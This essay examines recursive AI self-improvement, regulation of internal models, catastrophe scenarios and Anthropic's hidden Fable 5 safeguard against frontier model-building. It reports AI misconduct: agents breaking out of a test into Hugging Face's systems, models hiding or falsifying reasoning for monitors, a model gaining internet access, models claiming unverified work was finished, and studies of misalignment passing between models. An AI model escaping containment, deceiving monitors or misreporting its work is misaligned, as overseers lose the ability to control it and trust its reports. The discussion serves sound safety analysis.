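*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes indicators, with no single pass mark, for tracking automation and its effects on progress and oversight. It recommends that companies and independent groups track them because benchmarks may not reflect how much work AI does in practice. The indicators include how research spending is split between people and capital such as compute, what researchers spend their time on, and how often AI systems try to subvert the controls on them.

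Each of these measures can mislead by itself. Research compute, the capital part of the measure, made up 59% of OpenAI's combined spending on salaries and research compute in 2024. If compute spending then rose tenfold while salaries only doubled, capital's share would reach 88%, whether the new chips were running automated researchers or just bigger experiments. Data on how researchers spend their time would help to distinguish these two cases. If they had stopped writing code and running experiments and spent their days reading AI systems' reports, automation would be the better explanation. Counts of subversion by AI systems are harder to interpret, because a rise could mean worse behaviour or better detection. But they help to show whether people can still oversee the work, which neither the replacement test nor the doubling test measures.

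No law requires companies to use the same threshold figures. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a basis for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them choose their own thresholds.

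The rules are weakest for models that a developer uses only internally, which is where recursive self-improvement would begin. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) studied the American and European rules of 2025 and found that it was often unclear whether they covered internal systems at all. The rules that did cover them tended to call for an assessment at a single point in time, although a company can keep changing a model that it never releases. Regulators also know much less than the company about the models it is running. California has partly closed this gap by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public does not see them.

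Anthropic voluntarily goes further. Its risk reports have to cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and it promises an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than it has already described. But Zinner found no announcement of the November declaration in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors learned of it because the company was selling shares and had to keep its prospectus up to date. A developer that was not going public could have reached the same conclusion without telling anyone.

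## How a self-improvement loop could end in catastrophe

Fast AI progress could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, but Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could end badly: dangerous abilities could outgrow the defences against them, people could lose control of AI systems, or one company or state could become too powerful for anyone to check. Only the loss of control requires AI systems with bad aims, since the other two could happen with systems that did exactly what their users told them.

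### Attacks that arrive before the defences

A loop that made models better at research would probably also make them better at biology and hacking. Advanced AI would bring the dangers of these skills anyway, but an intelligence explosion would bring them sooner. Governments would have less time to prepare, or to agree that nobody should build AI with certain abilities.

This matters more because AI probably wouldn't speed up defence as much as attack in biology. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. If infections doubled every five days and mass vaccination took 100 days after the vaccine was designed, infections would double 20 times in those 100 days, a millionfold increase unless something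 else slowed the outbreak. Cutting the design time from a month to an hour would help, but it wouldn't shorten the 100 days.

According to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, Dario Amodei also sees an asymmetry between attack and defence in biology, but thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* describes a policy with that aim, differential technology development, which steers innovation so that protective technologies advance faster than dangerous ones. A fast loop would make this harder, because the order in which abilities arrived would depend on what the automated researchers happened to improve first.

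The argument assumes that a sudden rise in ability helps attackers more than defenders. That isn't true everywhere. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* uses simple models of invasions and cyberattacks in which growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders later. It is easy to see how this could happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each have the same chance *p* of finding any one of them, and defenders fix what they find. The number of flaws that attackers can still use is

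100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

which is 9 when *p* is 10%, 25 when it is 50%, and only 1 when it is 99%. A fast loop might even pass quickly through the dangerous middle.

But the calculation assumes that defenders fix flaws as soon as they find them. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, and that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to patching them. So even in hacking, where both sides can work at AI speed, defenders may have to wait for people and organisations to patch the flaws.

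Another objection is that AI may become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is good at everything else, which would give society more time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Chan's co-authors, replies in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that an AI can be very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. Uneven progress therefore helps only if AI still lacks something an attack requires.

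Physical limits are a better reason for doubt. Inventing a new weapon can require slow experiments and scarce materials, however clever the designer is. These limits might delay new kinds of weapons by years, but they would barely delay a software attack. They also slow the manufacture of vaccines and protective equipment.

Pachocki thinks the need to defend against other AI is the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness. The defensive systems would themselves have to be trustworthy, and a self-improvement loop could make that harder.

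### Flawed aims that pass from one model to the next

Misalignment, where an AI system has aims or behaviour its developers did not intend, could lead to catastrophe in a series of steps. As AI takes over AI research, people have fewer opportunities to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. They use AI systems to check other AI systems, although nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. A misaligned model then helps build its successor and passes on its flaws, either on purpose or by accident. The successor is more capable and harder to check, and it builds the next one. Eventually a system operates outside its developer's control and people can't shut it down. Chan and colleagues think the possible outcomes include human extinction.

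In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test went beyond their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Pachocki explains how a flaw might arise. Developers can reward good behaviour, but this works reliably only in situations similar to those in training. They can also train a model on examples of well-behaved AI, but later training on very hard goals may teach it to compromise its principles to achieve them. A self-improvement loop would worsen both problems by putting models in unfamiliar situations and training them on ever harder goals.

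Developers might not see the flaw, either. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and Pachocki says this method is becoming less dependable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, which gives them an incentive to make the reasoning look good. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it down. However, Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so new generations are not necessarily less aligned than earlier ones.

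Experimental evidence indicates that flaws can pass from one model to another through training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made it misaligned in unrelated conversations. They had this model produce lists of numbers, removed any with bad associations, such as 666, and trained an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. The copy gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the comparison models. Training on the misaligned model's worked solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect, even after the researchers filtered out wrong answers and visible signs of misalignment. This is worrying because developers often train models on earlier models' successful attempts at tasks.

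This hidden transfer worked only when the two models came from the same base model or from closely matched ones. A company that kept post-training a single base model would therefore be more exposed to it than one that pretrained a new network for every generation.

The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in small open models, using harmless traits such as a liking for wolves. It disappeared when they adjusted all of the student model's numbers in training instead of using LoRA, a method that adds a small set of new numbers and needs less computation. It also mostly faded when the instructions in the test differed from those in training. They couldn't examine how OpenAI trains GPT-4.1 for its customers, so they haven't shown that the original result is equally fragile, but their findings give good reason to doubt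 that every trait would pass down a long line of models.

Self-improvement can also introduce a flaw that the original model did not have. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained open models on their own responses, with each version teaching the next. They also gave the teacher an innocuous cue, such as the word "Excellent". At the start, the models gave safe answers to all 20 harmful requests in the training set. On a separate test, one model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%, while its performance in mathematics held up. Even a simulated user who praised the model for refusing made it less safe. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to the largest tested, at 32 billion parameters.

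Those figures come from whichever version scored worst. Specially selected harmless requests produced the effect, but randomly chosen ones did not. Complying with a harmful request is also different from a model pursuing its own aims, and a frontier developer would surely notice a jump from 31% to 97%. But the experiment shows that repeated self-training can erode safety unintentionally and without making the model worse at its other work.

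A rare flaw can become a catastrophe only if it grows faster than developers remove it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 task in 1,000, and each generation misbehaves 1.5 times as often as the one before. After ten generations, the rate is 58 in 1,000. If training instead halves the rate each generation, it falls to about one in a million. The first increase, from 1 to 1.5 in 1,000, is hard to detect. Testers need about 78,000 tasks for each model to have an 80% chance of telling the two rates apart. Software can run that many, but only in the kinds of situations that testers have thought of.

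*SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for safeguards on self-improving models, recommends measuring how far each model has drifted from the first model instead of from the previous one. If a developer accepts any model that is at most one percentage point less safe than the previous one, the model after twenty generations could be twenty points less safe than the first, even though every model passed its check.

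The most hopeful reply is that safety research would speed up too. Anthropic thinks well-aligned models might find solutions people have missed, or be wise enough to halt development if they found none. Its agents have had success on the problem of weak models supervising stronger ones, which gives this some support. A model with its own aims might also hesitate to build a successor, since it couldn't be sure the successor would share them.

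But automated research may advance capability sooner than safety, because it is much easier to measure a training method's speed than to tell whether a model will behave well when it thinks nobody is watching. The model doing the safety research might also be flawed. Anthropic concedes that people may be unable to build the tools needed to tell whether misalignment is shrinking or compounding. Faster safety research makes catastrophe less likely, but nobody has shown that it would keep up with capability research.

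### A lead too large for anyone to check

Good's condition that the machine be docile does not protect against misuse by its owner. Courts, elections, rival companies and foreign armies restrain the powerful only as long as nobody can vastly outperform everyone else. Chan and colleagues worry that an intelligence explosion could end that balance. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. People with secret access to the best models might use them to persuade key decision-makers. In the longer run, a government that had automated its main functions would need the cooperation of fewer people, so fewer people could stop it by refusing.

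A self-improvement loop could turn a small lead in time into a large lead in ability. Suppose a rival is three months behind, and the leader starts a loop that makes progress ten times faster. When the rival starts the same loop three months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace, and the gap between their systems is ten times what it was.

This could end in domination only if the leader turned better AI into power before others caught up. Technology usually spreads, and Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that continued, nobody could keep a monopoly for long. But if progress were ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the usual pace, and a leader could slow the spread by keeping its best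 models secret. Spread would also give the same abilities to more of the people who might use them in attacks.

Power also depends on soldiers, factories and public consent, which software can't produce in a week. This is a serious objection to the idea that a company could take over a country soon after its models pulled ahead. It is weaker for cyberattacks and persuasion, which need little physical equipment. Even a lead that wasn't decisive could cause a war if a rival state feared it enough to strike first. Chan and colleagues note that gains in areas where defence has the advantage could instead make relations more stable.

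There is less direct evidence for this danger than for inherited misalignment. Researchers can test whether one model's flaws pass to another, but they can't test whether a three-year lead in AI would let a state disarm its rivals.

### What speed adds

All of these things could happen with AI that people developed slowly. Faster development mainly leaves people fewer chances to notice and correct mistakes.

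Suppose it takes three months to notice a flaw, find its cause and test a repair. A company that builds a new generation of models every year can fix the problem before the next one, but a company that builds one every two weeks will go through six generations in that time. If the flaw became 50% more common with each generation, it would be about 11 times as common by the end, in models that were also more capable. How fast the loop could run depends mostly on the returns to research effort and the supply of compute.

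The loop might also be slow enough for people to keep up with. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says experiments in which AI trained AI have produced only minor improvements. If that continues, people will have about as much time to make corrections as they do now.

Speed would also put pressure on institutions outside the AI companies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns of a rapid succession of hard-to-reverse decisions about matters such as new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and the moral status of digital beings. Forethought expects a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a government would face forty years' worth of new technology in a four-year term, and would still be choosing policies for the early inventions when the later ones arrived.

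A slower loop gives people time to investigate an accident, pass a law or abandon a method that keeps producing bad models, but the extra time helps only if they use it. Misalignment that grew slowly could be easier to ignore than a sudden failure, and a public used to small incidents might not react to a larger one. A slowdown would also have to include the least cautious developers, who could otherwise catch up.

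### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Nobody can calculate the probability of such an outcome from past cases, so the published numbers are personal judgements. The most quoted comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reported that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low and was worried about future systems that might improve themselves.

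Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several other estimates.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade of September 2026 | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI causes human extinction | None given | 10–20% |
| Elon Musk | AI causes human extinction | None given | Up to 20% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |

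All four estimates cover the danger from AI as a whole, including misuse by people, not from recursive self-improvement alone. They also describe different outcomes, since things could go very badly without human extinction.

Paul Christiano made the narrower claim that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and most people could then die. This claim does not include an estimate of how likely that condition is. But Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano also saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. This is notable because he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually.

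Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the criticism that people who give such odds are only reporting a gut feeling. That is a good reason not to care much about the difference between 10% and 20%, but not to treat the risk as zero, because a confident prediction of safety would need evidence too. Some critics suspect that AI companies use these warnings to promote their products, though the September debate began with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic.

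Estimates for existing models are much lower. Axios cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's report, notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before. Both ratings are compatible with Hubinger's estimate, because they cover only the models Anthropic had in summer 2026, while Hubinger's estimate covers all models that anyone might build over the following decade.

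## Why a developer might restrict outside access to such a model

If a self-improvement loop could end in catastrophe, the developer of a model that might start one has a reason to restrict outside access to it. The developer can withhold the model, offer it only to vetted partners, or sell it to everyone but block requests that would help customers build their own frontier models. Anthropic tried blocking such requests in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and had to change its approach within two days.

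### The safety case

One careless developer could cause a catastrophe that affects everyone, so the danger grows with the number of developers running a loop. Suppose a careful company has a 2% chance of losing control of its AI systems. If four less careful companies, each with a 5% chance, start loops too, the chance that at least one of the five loses control is

1 − 0.98 × 0.95^4 ≈ 20%

These percentages are made up, and the calculation treats the companies' failures as independent. But even if all five were as careful as the first, the total would be nearly 10%. A bigger weakness is that the calculation assumes the other four couldn't start without the first company's model. If their own models are only a few months behind, refusing them access only delays their loops.

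A developer also has less control over its model when another company uses it. Anthropic considered whether Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, might undermine research at another frontier developer and so make that company's later models more dangerous. Anthropic thought this unlikely because the model showed no consistent goals of this kind, but acknowledged that it can monitor customers much less closely than its own staff. If rivals don't use the model for important research, it has fewer chances to cause this harm.

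Restricting access can also preserve the time a leading developer has for safety work. A company can spend three months testing a model and still be first if its nearest rival is four months behind, but not if the rival is only one month behind. The lead also matters under Anthropic's policy, because one of its commitments to delay dangerous development applies only when the company has a clear lead.

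Rivals can shorten that lead through distillation, in which they train a "student" model on a stronger model's answers. The stronger model's written reasoning is especially useful for this, and in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert suspects that developers can't fully stop people from extracting it without making the model much less intelligent. Rivals also learn from a release without copying any answers. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, competitors copied the key ideas of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, within months. Restrictions can therefore slow rivals down, but the leader still has to choose to spend the extra time on safety.

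A developer might also restrict access because hostile states could benefit from the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes a company spokesperson who said that the United States and its allies were ahead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them. Anthropic did not want Claude to erode that lead by, for example, optimising an adversary's chips. If better software let each chip do 50% more work, a country short of chips would gain as much as if it had bought 50% more of them. Models are already very good at this kind of work. In one Anthropic test of speeding up low-level code, Mythos 5 made the code run up to 431 times as fast. Anthropic treats a 300-fold gain as equivalent to 40 hours of human effort.

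However, a state that stole the model could ignore every restriction on customers. Anthropic conceded that a sophisticated, determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance through theft. A state that stole the whole model would also get its research abilities.

Finally, a developer can relax a restriction later, but it can't always undo a release. It can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded. It can quickly switch off a model that runs on its own machines, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June after the US Department of Commerce issued an export-control directive. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, about three weeks after the suspension. But switching off a model doesn't take back the code customers have already written with it,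 or a rival model they have already trained on its answers. When the danger is uncertain, this is a good argument for starting with narrow access and widening it later.

### The Fable 5 safeguard

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The launch announcement listed safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When software called a classifier detected a request in one of these areas, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user got a notice. Anthropic described another safeguard only in the model's 319-page system card. It covered requests for help building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or setting up the systems that prepare data and spread a training run across many machines.

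Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a technical barrier would also work against people willing to break the terms. The original text also cited recent models' ability "to accelerate their own development", but Anthropic dropped this phrase when it revised the document two days later.

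Anthropic did not think Fable 5 could replace its researchers. It examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version by its own staff. In 41 of them the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. METR tested an early version and thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The safeguard was therefore a precaution against helping rivals go faster, and Anthropic introduced it well before it had a model it thought could run a self-improvement loop alone.

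At first, users could not see the safeguard. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original description, which says Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, add "steering vectors" that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or apply a small amount of extra training. The user would still get an answer, but a weaker one than the model could give. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, but Anthropic tracked signs of distress in the model and found no increase in the version it launched.

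Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It could affect a much larger share of those organisations' own traffic. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard could weaken about 30% of the answers they received. If they sent 1%, it could weaken about 3% of them.

One practical argument was that a hidden safeguard is harder to defeat. People who want to get round a safeguard often try many versions of a request until one gets through. A notice that a request was blocked makes this much easier, whereas a slightly worse answer is hard to recognise. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards have to withstand such probing, which takes time to get right. With an invisible safeguard, the company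 could target requests more narrowly, release the model sooner and flag few harmless requests by mistake.

This doesn't explain why Anthropic used visible safeguards against hacking and biological weapons, where it had at least as much reason to worry about people getting round them. Secrecy also removed a source of corrections, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out. Anthropic had improved earlier safeguards partly because users complained that they blocked harmless requests, but users could not report mistakes they couldn't see. AI safety researchers often train and modify models themselves, and many could not tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard.

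The backlash began within hours. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, objected to a model that would silently corrupt its replies to slow research that might conflict with its maker's goals. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Lambert called the policy "anti-science". Ball, who has often discussed AI risk seriously, said the policy greatly strengthened the argument that companies had used safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the restrictions would hinder research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Futurism quotes Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, who felt that Anthropic was telling the public, "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research".

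By 10 June, Anthropic had stopped hiding the restriction, though it kept the restriction in place. It apologised, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." In Claude's own apps, flagged requests now went to Opus 4.8 with a notice. Developers using the paid API got a refusal with a reason, and could choose to have Opus 4.8 answer automatically.

The new version was more transparent but probably less precise. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers, and one reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader found the answers good enough that only the notice revealed the switch. This shows how hard the original safeguard would have been to detect, though it also suggests that some users lost little by being switched.

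One estimate of how much others lost comes from the test in which a model speeds up the training of a small language model. After fixing a hardware problem that had distorted earlier scores, Anthropic measured an average speedup of about 70 times for Mythos 5 and 33 times for Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.7, which was already public, reached 51 times, so on this narrow task a rival with access to it had more than two thirds of the best available speedup. The gap was wider on FrontierCode Diamond, a set of difficult software problems, where Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%.

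It is unclear whether the restriction still exists. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) says that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable 5.2 to everyone, but does not list a restriction on model-building alongside them. Anthropic's September summary of Fable 5.1 used similar wording. Neither description shows that Anthropic removed the restriction, because the June launch announcement also left it out.

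### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview was mainly about hacking, though people often confuse it with the later Fable 5 safeguard. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Understanding AI, it produced working attacks on part of the Firefox browser in 72% of attempts, compared with less than 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a model as good.

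| | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Fable 5's model-building safeguard, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Attackers could find and exploit software flaws | Other developers could build dangerous models faster |
| Who could use the model | About 50 organisations | The public |
| What Anthropic restricted | The whole model | Requests for help with building frontier models |

A developer that restricts a model because it could help hackers has a reason to widen access over time, since attackers can no longer use flaws that have been repaired. Anthropic released a model of the same class two months later, with safeguards against hacking. The risk that a model will help a careless developer build other models instead grows as models get better at AI research, and no equivalent of a software patch would make that help safe. A company that accepts this reasoning may restrict each new model more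 than the last.

The two restrictions overlapped in practice. Google and Microsoft were among the partners with access to Mythos Preview, but their terms limited them to cybersecurity, so neither could openly use it to build AI models. Understanding AI also suggests more self-interested reasons for holding the model back. Anthropic was short of compute, and Mythos Preview was expensive to run, at five times the price of Opus 4.6. Keeping it from competitors might also have protected Anthropic's lead. Still, the evidence of its hacking ability was strong enough on its own to justify a delay.

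### Who could actually start a loop

Besides a model, an outsider needs a large amount of compute to start recursive self-improvement at the frontier. It has to run the automated researchers, carry out their experiments, and train each successor. A university laboratory or a criminal gang could use Fable 5 to improve a small model, but not to build a model better than Fable 5.

Paid access supplies part of that compute, because the model runs on the developer's chips. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens at launch, according to Interconnects. If an automated researcher produced 500,000 tokens in a working day, as Chan and colleagues assume, running 10,000 such researchers would cost about $250,000 a day, not counting the text they had to read. Many large companies could afford that for a while. Refusing access would therefore deny an outsider both the model and the compute to run many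 copies of it. Even with access, the outsider would still have to find chips for experiments and training.

Restricting access to the model could stop only a few organisations from running a frontier self-improvement loop. The leading companies have strong models of their own and would lose little. Groups with hardly any compute couldn't run such a loop even with access. The restriction would most affect organisations with many chips but a weaker model, such as a state or a rich company. Stopping even one of those could matter a great deal if it would have been careless.

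A restriction on all customers is a poor way to single out these organisations. It blocks an academic studying how training works as well as a company with a hundred thousand chips, although the academic poses much less danger. A limit based on each customer's compute would make more sense in principle. But while Anthropic sees what customers ask, it can't easily see how many chips they own elsewhere or whether a small account belongs to a large company. Software efficiency also keeps improving, so the compute needed to do something dangerous will probably fall.

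The main limitation of the Fable 5 safeguard was that it applied to customers and not to Anthropic, although Futurism describes it as an attempt to stop Fable 5 from improving itself. Anthropic's researchers were using the same underlying model for their work before its release. METR later estimated that the company's pace of progress had doubled, mostly because of AI. If a self-improvement loop is most likely to begin in Anthropic's research, restricting everyone else reduces the number of loops that might follow but does not prevent the first one. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse, that everyone except the leading laboratory should be able to use its best model for frontier research.

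### Commercial advantage

Anthropic would have had good business reasons for the safeguard even if recursive self-improvement were impossible. A company that spends billions on a model doesn't want its rivals to use that model to catch up. Anthropic's consumer terms, as quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, forbid customers to develop competing products, including by training any machine-learning model. Anthropic told Fortune that such terms are standard in the industry. Understanding AI notes that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's and xAI's access to its coding agent over the previous year for breaking these terms. Anthropic had also filed confidential paperwork for its share sale about a week before releasing Fable 5. The system card refers to the original version of the safeguard under the heading "competitive use safeguards".

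Lambert made the commercial objection most directly, arguing in Interconnects that Anthropic had mixed reasonable safety policies with "market entrenchment tactics". He asked why, if the danger were the real concern, AI research didn't get the same visible classifier as hacking and biology. Anthropic soon provided one, which Lambert welcomed, though he said it didn't fully restore trust. His question was a good argument against keeping the restriction secret, but it doesn't count against a visible one.

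The details of the restriction suggest both safety and competitive motives. If Anthropic had only wanted to suppress competition, it could have blocked far more, because its terms cover almost any AI model a customer might train, while the restriction covered only frontier development. It also chose to sell a very capable model to the public, including to people who would use it for other AI research. However, Anthropic said it was concerned about developers with weaker safeguards, but it did not exempt those with good ones, so a rival more careful than Anthropic would have faced the same restriction.

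Anthropic's stated purpose makes its safety and commercial motives harder to separate. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), the company argues that being at the frontier lets it develop safety practices that competitors might copy, and gives it credibility when it warns governments. It says there are limits to what it would do to preserve that position. But anyone who accepts the argument will regard protecting Anthropic's lead as good for both safety and business, and will find it easy to justify a rule that serves both.

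In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from using the model to build frontier models, whether those reasons were competitive, about safety or both, and that its serious mistake was doing so without telling users. That seems right as a judgement of what a company may do with its own product, but it doesn't settle whether the restriction makes a catastrophe less likely, which is what Anthropic said it was for.

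Mixed motives give outsiders a reason to ask for more than the company's word. Anthropic already lets vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for the less restricted Mythos models, and it could offer the same to AI safety researchers and to developers that pass an independent review of their safeguards. It could also publish how many requests it blocks and let an outside group check a sample. Both measures would reduce its commercial advantage, so taking them would be better evidence of a safety motive than another statement.

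## The case against keeping such a model in-house

The Fable 5 safeguard left Anthropic free to use its best model for frontier research. Some critics would instead restrict only the leading company. Others would bar every company from using a model to build its successor until the public has also had access to that model.

### Restricting the leader

Howard (2026) made the first proposal in a Twitter thread in June. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, and everyone else would get access to it. This would let rivals catch up without letting the leader use its best model to pull further ahead. Howard concluded that the frontier would stop advancing "by definition" and that the rule would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power.

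The rule would probably do less than that. It would limit how far one company could get ahead of the others, but not how far they could all advance together. If company B used company A's model to build a better one, the ban would pass to B, and A could then use B's model to retake the lead. Two companies could go on like this for years. The leader could also keep doing research with its second-best model, which might be only a few months older, or escape the ban by keeping its best model out of the rankings.

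Howard doesn't want to slow recursive self-improvement and would rather open it up to as many people as possible. But he argues that if a company has the best model and says the process needs slowing, then to be consistent it should first make sure that it can't use that model itself. Anthropic usually answers that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. This answer assumes that Anthropic is the careful company, which outsiders can't easily check without access to its in-house models.

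### Too dangerous to release, but still in use

By November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest models, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Mills (2026) reported their views for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

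The two dozen sources are anonymous and too few to show how common their views are in companies with thousands of employees. But Anthropic conceded the main point. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers how it uses models itself. The spokesperson also said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

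METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had made this argument almost two years earlier. Staff might misuse an internal model, the model might act against its developer's wishes, and thieves might steal it even if nobody was using it. Internal models have now caused trouble. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access.

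On 2 December, Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, used the employees' worry to argue against internal use. If a company's monitoring can't reliably catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, it can't be trusted to catch a group of AI agents corrupting the next model's training data or weakening its containment. The second failure is worse because the next model may inherit the flaw and will also be more capable. Patel compares the company to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, puts the argument more simply, saying that a company should take the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one.

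Patel goes further and says that the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. That isn't quite right, because a public release adds the problem of malicious users. Suppose a model's safeguards fail in 1 of every 100,000 attempts to get help with a weapon. If members of the public make 1,000 such attempts a day, one will succeed about every 100 days, whereas a company's vetted researchers may never try. Even an honest, well-aligned model could therefore be safer inside the company than outside.

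Patel's argument is therefore strong when a company withholds a model because it doesn't trust the model, as Mills's sources described. It is weaker when the company mainly distrusts the users, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. A company may have both reasons, and outsiders have to rely on its word about which matters more.

### Why the gap would widen

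Patel expects the models companies release to fall further and further behind the ones they use themselves. A public release takes work that does nothing for AI research, such as building safeguards, dealing with lawyers and cloud partners, and training the model to make slides. Releases might also become unpopular if each new model replaced another group of workers. A company could also expect to earn much more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a bit more use of its current models.

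Even a constant delay would matter more as progress accelerated. *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 essay, illustrates this with a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The table shows how many times faster software research goes with the best internal model and with older ones.

| Date in the scenario | Best internal model | Model 3 months behind | Model 6 months behind |
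|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | About 2 times | About 1.5 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

In the scenario, someone using a three-month-old model in June 2028 still has about 70% of the insiders' speed. Eight months later, a three-month lag leaves them with about 11%. According to the essay, these figures probably overstate the gap, because outsiders do other kinds of work in which AI helps less. The scenario also assumes an intelligence explosion, and without one a three-month lag would matter about as much as it does now.

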